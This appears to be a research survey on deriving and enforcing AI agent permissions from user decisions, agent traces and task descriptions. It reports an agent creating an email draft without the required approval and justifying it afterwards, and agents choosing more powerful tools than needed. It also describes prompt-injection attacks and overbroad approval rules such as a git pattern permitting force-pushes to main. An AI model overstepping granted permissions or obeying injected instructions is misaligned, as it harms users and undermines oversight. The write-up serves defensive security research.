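The phone model made roughly 90% of its decisions with high confidence, and 96.2% of those were correct. But the phones in that study recorded a sensitive request about every six seconds, so asking users about the remaining 10% would have interrupted them about once a minute.

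Asking only about uncertain cases also leaves confident mistakes uncorrected. If the model confidently grants a permission the user doesn't want, the user sees no prompt and the model gets no new answer to learn from. Wu and colleagues say a complete system would need ways for users to revoke permissions and give feedback, but these help only if the user notices the mistake.

Here too, error rates varied widely around the average, both between users and between types of data. Accuracy was 97.6% for the fifth of users whom the model predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. It was 49% for one person who shared freely in some areas of life but not in others. The model also denied 87.5% of the requests for payment details that participants wanted to allow.

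The calculation also covers only requests to which users had given a lasting answer. On average, participants chose "always share" 34% of the time and "never share" 11% of the time, so more than half the time they chose to be asked again. The test doesn't show how well the model would predict what they would decide when asked again.

### Approvals as training data

A model trained on permission decisions treats every click on "allow" as evidence of what the user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent's actions depended partly on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, the researchers advise against treating them as stable preferences.

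Many users admit to approving requests without much thought. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts. For example, a prompt may show only the command `python3 setup.py`, not what the script will do. Approving the command is poor evidence that the user would accept everything the script does.

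Research on code review suggests that scrutiny may also decline over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval rates for changes written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

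Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers paid less attention as the task became familiar. But they didn't measure code quality directly, and the agents may have improved, which would also have given reviewers less to comment on. Reviewing code takes more deliberate effort than answering a permission prompt, so the size of the change may not carry over to prompts.

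Careless approvals could seriously damage a permission model without lowering its test score. Suppose a user wants to refuse 300 of 1,000 requests but reads only half the prompts and clicks "allow" on the rest. The record will then contain about 150 mistaken approvals. A model that reproduced the user's answers perfectly would score 100% on accuracy while granting about half of the requests the user wanted to refuse.

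Collecting more answers can make the training data worse. One version of the phone model needed an average of 24 prompts per user, compared with 12 for asking at first use. Wijesekera and colleagues warned that the extra prompts could habituate users and make their answers less reliable.

People also give conflicting answers for good reasons. Earlier researchers had removed cases in which a user first refused an app a permission and later allowed it. Wijesekera and colleagues object that such conflicts occur nearly half the time in real use and often reflect a change in circumstances. Removing them would discard some of the most useful evidence about context, but keeping them all also keeps the careless clicks, which can't be identified from the answers alone.

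Participants in both prediction studies probably answered more carefully than users of a working agent would. The phones prompted participants only about once a day, and Wu and colleagues warned participants with every permission question that the assistant might request unnecessary data. However, the answers had no consequences in either study, so participants had less reason to think hard about them.

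### Rules that users write themselves

An agent could ask users to set rules in advance instead of predicting what they want. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

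One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a language model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

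| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Approval rate when asked about overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Language model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User writes rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but blocked the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable. Rules did poorly mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked no necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

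The experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more overreach when asked. Every action outside the assigned tasks also counted as overreach, even if the participant welcomed it. All 31 people in the rule-writing group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight did so, perhaps because they found it helpful. The day was simulated, so a bad decision had no real consequences for participants.

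In 56 cases, a participant whose rule was "ask" had said before the simulation that the agent should never take that kind of action. When the agent asked, participants approved 24 of the 56, whereas a model trained on their earlier answers would have refused them all. Yan could not tell whether the participants had reconsidered or become less careful.

### How agents obtain and enforce permissions

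*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. Six let users write policies in ordinary language, and five predict a policy from context, such as the user's current request. Only Wu and colleagues' system predicts permissions from a limited set of the user's past decisions.

A predicted permission also has to be enforced, and Wu and colleagues leave that to other systems. Twelve of the proposals enforce permissions with ordinary software or the user's direct approval, which is more predictable than having a language model judge each action. But only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others update their policies from users' decisions without a way to undo the update, so one careless approval could have a lasting effect.

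Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These mostly relied on frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with one tool set to "Needs approval". When questioned, it replied that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Such products change quickly, so this behavior may not last.

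An agent could also use past decisions to suggest a rule instead of silently predicting the next answer. Yan suggests that if someone repeatedly approves messages to the same colleague, the agent could offer to allow them automatically while still asking about new recipients. The user could check the rule before accepting it, and ordinary software could enforce it. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the interface was designed to offer them. A tired user might still accept a bad suggestion without reading it, but a rule limited to one colleague would do less damage than "Always Allow".

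## Deriving an AI agent's permissions from its recorded actions

A user's answers cover only the actions an agent has asked about. An agent trace, which records the agent's tool calls and other actions in order, also shows what the agent did without asking. Mining a policy from traces is similar to running a new program in AppArmor's complain mode. But static analysis cannot fill the gaps in the traces, because an agent has no fixed program to analyze. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that an agent's language model "represents all possible programs at once". Often there is also no developer to write a policy, only a user who may know little about security.

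### What a trace contains

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), an agent's message stream typically contains the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the model's intermediate reasoning and its visible answers. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes mining such records to find abnormal behavior and diagnose failures. A policy miner uses the same records to determine what the agent is allowed to do next.

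Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, write a trace as the user's prompt followed by the tool calls:

trace = (prompt, call 1, call 2, …, call n)

The trace records each call's tool name, arguments and result. For every argument, it also records where the value came from and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. If a user writes "pay the bill in bills.txt", the trace might contain one call that reads the file and another that makes a payment, with a note that the account number came from the file.

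A policy can limit which tools an agent calls, with what arguments, and in what order. Order matters because steps that are harmless separately can be harmful in sequence. Suppose an agent reads a personnel file and summarizes it in one run, and in another run summarizes a product and emails the summary to a customer. A policy that checks only whether each tool may follow the one before it would also let the agent email a customer a summary of the personnel file. Requiring the whole preceding sequence to match a recorded run would prevent this, but it could also block a harmless run with one extra step.

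### From 60 runs to a policy

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, present a system that learns all three kinds of limit:

1. During a staging phase, users give the agent ordinary tasks while a monitoring tool records its runs.
2. The system builds a graph of the tool sequences in those runs. Afterwards, the agent may follow only paths in this graph.
3. For each tool, the system turns every recorded call into a list of 150 numbers. They represent the tool and its input, the agent's stated reasoning, the result, and measurements such as the time of day. The system then groups similar calls.
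4. It derives a rule from each group. Measurements must stay within the range observed in the group, and text must match a pattern based on shared beginnings and endings. A language model condenses the patterns.

A call succeeds if it follows an allowed path and matches at least one rule for its tool:

allowed = path in graph AND (rule 1 OR rule 2 OR …)

In one published example, a research agent may read files between 07:33 and 20:25, after listing the contents of a directory. Abaev and colleagues say that the policy limits it to text files in the folders Cars and AI, with further restrictions on names in the AI folder. The pattern they print is broader:

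```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The vertical bars separate alternatives, and the last alternative matches any path without spaces. The agent could therefore read `./HR/salaries.txt`, and the restrictions on Cars and AI have no effect. The policy is readable, but an administrator could easily overlook this.

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent. They generated 100 ordinary tasks for each, used 60 for staging and 40 for testing, and added ten tasks with harmful or incorrect inputs.

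| Application | Wrong grants | Wrong denials | Ordinary runs spoiled by the agent's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Half of the wrong denials involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other half involved departures from the workflows in the staging runs. The last column covers cases where the agent invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. The system flagged these actions, and Abaev and colleagues reasonably did not count them as wrong denials.

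Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the rate of wrong grants precisely. Two led to wrong grants, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. Some of the harmful inputs were also easy to catch. One was a request for the research assistant to send its report to `gracewilson@@mail`, which a simple format check would reject. A real attacker would use a valid address, perhaps a Gmail address, which one of the ordinary tasks also used.

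Surprisingly, the pattern for the file-writing tool was looser with less staging data. It accepted practically any text after ten recorded inputs, but was much narrower after 60. A short staging phase can therefore give an agent far too much access with this method. Natarajan's learner might be expected to give too little, because it starts with the tightest policy and widens it only when a new example requires it.

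### The same address in two different tasks

Even an accurate list of past arguments may not distinguish legitimate actions from attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal describe an office agent that sometimes emails a woman called Lily at the user's request. In another task, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but text the agent reads along the way tells it to email Lily a message from an attacker. This is prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over the agent. A list of permitted addresses must either include Lily and let the attack through, or leave her out and block legitimate messages.

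Their system, Agent-Sentry, therefore also looks at where the address came from. It learns from labeled runs that include successful attacks, so it has examples of what to block as well as what to allow. A gradient-boosting model classifies each call as allow, block or uncertain, using features such as the preceding tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. For uncertain calls, the system checks the argument values and their sources against past harmless runs. If the call is still uncertain, a language model compares it with the user's request. In Lily's case, the user never asked for an email, so the model blocks the call.

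In a test on 5,380 runs, most of them on tasks written by a language model, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. When Sequeira and Iqbal then tested the trained system on runs from a separate set of handwritten tasks, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. They attribute the drop partly to new tool sequences and partly to prompts that omitted details such as account numbers, which the agent got from files instead.

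A simpler version, which replaces the gradient-boosting model with combinations of handwritten checks, allowed 79.1% of harmless runs on the same tasks. Unlike the gradient-boosting version, it allows a call by default if the call matches none of its learned combinations.

### When a coding assistant remembers an approval

Coding assistants already turn single actions into lasting permissions. According to *From Approval to Abuse* (2026), Codex CLI and Claude Code let users approve a reusable rule based on a command the agent has proposed. Later commands that match the rule run without another prompt.

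*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, explains how one of them, OpenCode, turns an approval into a rule. The approval prompt shows the exact command, but "always allow" saves a broader pattern. OpenCode uses a list of about 130 entries, generated by a language model, to determine how many words of the command to keep. It keeps two words for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, so choosing "always allow" for one commit produces the rule `git commit *`.

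A hypothetical assistant shows how such a rule can go wrong. Suppose it has run `git push origin feature-login` 40 times. Each time, this uploads its work on a login page to a separate branch, where colleagues can review it before it becomes part of the main version. A tool could save the exact command or either of two patterns, in which the asterisk stands for any text:

| New command | Exact command | `git push origin feature-*` | `git push *` |
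|---|---|---|---|
| `git push origin feature-login` | runs | runs | runs |
| `git push origin feature-search` | asks | runs | runs |
| `git push origin feature-login:main` | asks | runs | runs |
| `git push --force origin main` | asks | asks | runs |

The broadest pattern permits the last command, which can overwrite colleagues' work in the main version. The narrower pattern is also unsafe because it permits `feature-login:main`. In Git, a colon separates the local branch from its destination, so this sends unreviewed code directly to the main version.

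All 40 log entries fit all three rules, so a longer log of the same command would not help choose between them. A safer rule would work out the command's destination instead of comparing its text. OpenCode similarly works out which files a file command affects and asks separately about any outside the project. The company could also protect the main branch on its server, which would stop both harmful commands even if a user, tired of prompts, had accepted the broadest pattern.

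### When the agent produces the evidence

A trace shows what the agent chose to do, which may be more than its task required. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite tests in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of 544 scenarios. If an agent checks a setting with an administrator's tool when a read-only one would do, a policy mined from that run will allow the administrator's tool.

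Employees can also influence their own logs, but an agent often supplies both the action and the explanation for it. AgentGuardian uses the agent's stated reasoning when it groups calls, and Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. Agent-Sentry checks these reports against the text of the claimed source, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this only reduces the problem.

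When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the agent's mistakes spoiled 24 ordinary runs instead of 4 for the research assistant, and 13 instead of 2 for IT support. They report that smaller models' planning errors also got into the traces and made the resulting policies worse.

Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during staging, and suggest that a minimum-frequency filter or manual review could remove rare or abnormal inputs. A frequency filter works best when mistakes are independent, but a company may run many copies of one agent. Suppose 1,000 copies read the same web page, which contains a hidden instruction to upload a password file, and 600 of them obey. A filter that discards actions found in fewer than 5% of runs would keep these uploads, all with the same cause. Widespread misuse could then become a permission, as with the hospital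 guards.

Counting all runs that read the same web page as a single run would help with the hidden instruction, but not with a flaw in the model itself, which could appear in thousands of unrelated tasks.

Agents also change tasks much faster than most employees change jobs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. To summarize the open issues in one project, it needs two read-only tools. Its next task, fixing a failed build, requires permission to change code, and the one after that may involve another project. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools in every project the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. A policy mined from all three tasks would let the assistant change code when it was only supposed to summarize issues, and a policy mined from the first task alone would prevent it from fixing the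 build.

Changing the model can also make a policy outdated. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill, a written description of how to do something, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the context.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and letting it borrow others for a limited time. Borrowing would draw on a budget, and powerful permissions and repeated requests would use up more of it. If the agent kept having a legitimate need for a permission, the owner could make it permanent. The agent's permissions could then adapt to new work, but its behavior would again become evidence for giving it more access, so the results would depend heavily on how carefully the owner checks that the need is legitimate. The researchers have not yet tested the idea.

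### Computing permissions from the task

An agent usually receives its task as text before starting, so a system can try to predict the permissions the task requires from that text instead of from past runs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), for example, extracts a plan from the user's prompt that specifies the expected tools, their arguments and the order of calls, then checks the agent's calls against it.

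In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that combines such predictions with fixed rules. It grants a permission only if the user's department may have it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no written prohibition forbids the resulting combination of permissions. The data were 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the minimum permissions it needed, out of 15 possible.

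Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on a company's own computers, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The comparison included Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only six examples, and a simple method based on word frequencies.

| Classifier | Tasks with an unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
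| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |

To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk. All 15 together are worth 31 points, which is an agent's exposure if it holds everything:

exposure removed = points of withheld permissions / 31

Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding RoBERTa, at a slightly stricter setting than in the table, raised this to 84.4%. The score also rises when a system withholds permissions that the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. But the permissions that remained were mostly necessary. They totaled 4.85 points per task on average, of which about 0.53, or 11%, were unnecessary. However, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

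Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use, which required wrong denials on fewer than 10% of tasks and an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The loosest setting for Claude reduced wrong denials to 10% of tasks, but its precision was only 0.70. The strictest setting for RoBERTa had a precision of 0.94 but produced wrong denials on 27% of tasks.

Some of these errors come from the list of permissions rather than the classifier. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's unnecessary grants. If one permission covers both sales totals and salaries, no classifier can grant access to the totals alone. Noyan therefore recommends splitting the database permission by how sensitive the data is.

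The written prohibitions added nothing while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. One rule removed web access from any agent that could read uploaded files. Every department was allowed to read uploaded files, so the rule blocked tasks that needed the web but involved no upload. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both of the permissions that the relevant rule kept apart. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions, but did not test this.

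All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't measure resistance to attack. Noyan warns that if an attacker can alter the task description, the classifier will grant whatever permissions the altered task seems to need.

Planning too strictly from the user's request can block harmless work, because an agent may discover what it has to do only while doing it. Sequeira and Iqbal tested CaMeL, a system that derives the expected steps from the request and enforces them. It blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though they were comparing CaMeL with their own system.

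### Criteria for judging these systems

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential action an agent takes should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. They also argue that people should be able to intervene while the agent is working.

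The tests of AgentGuardian, Agent-Sentry and Noyan's system measured wrong denials, but none measured how much extra work these denials would make for users. If a company gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day, then at Noyan's rate of 23%, about 230 would either fail or need someone to grant more access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. If all 230 tasks led to requests, people would approve about 214 at that rate, whether or not they had checked that the task needed the permission.
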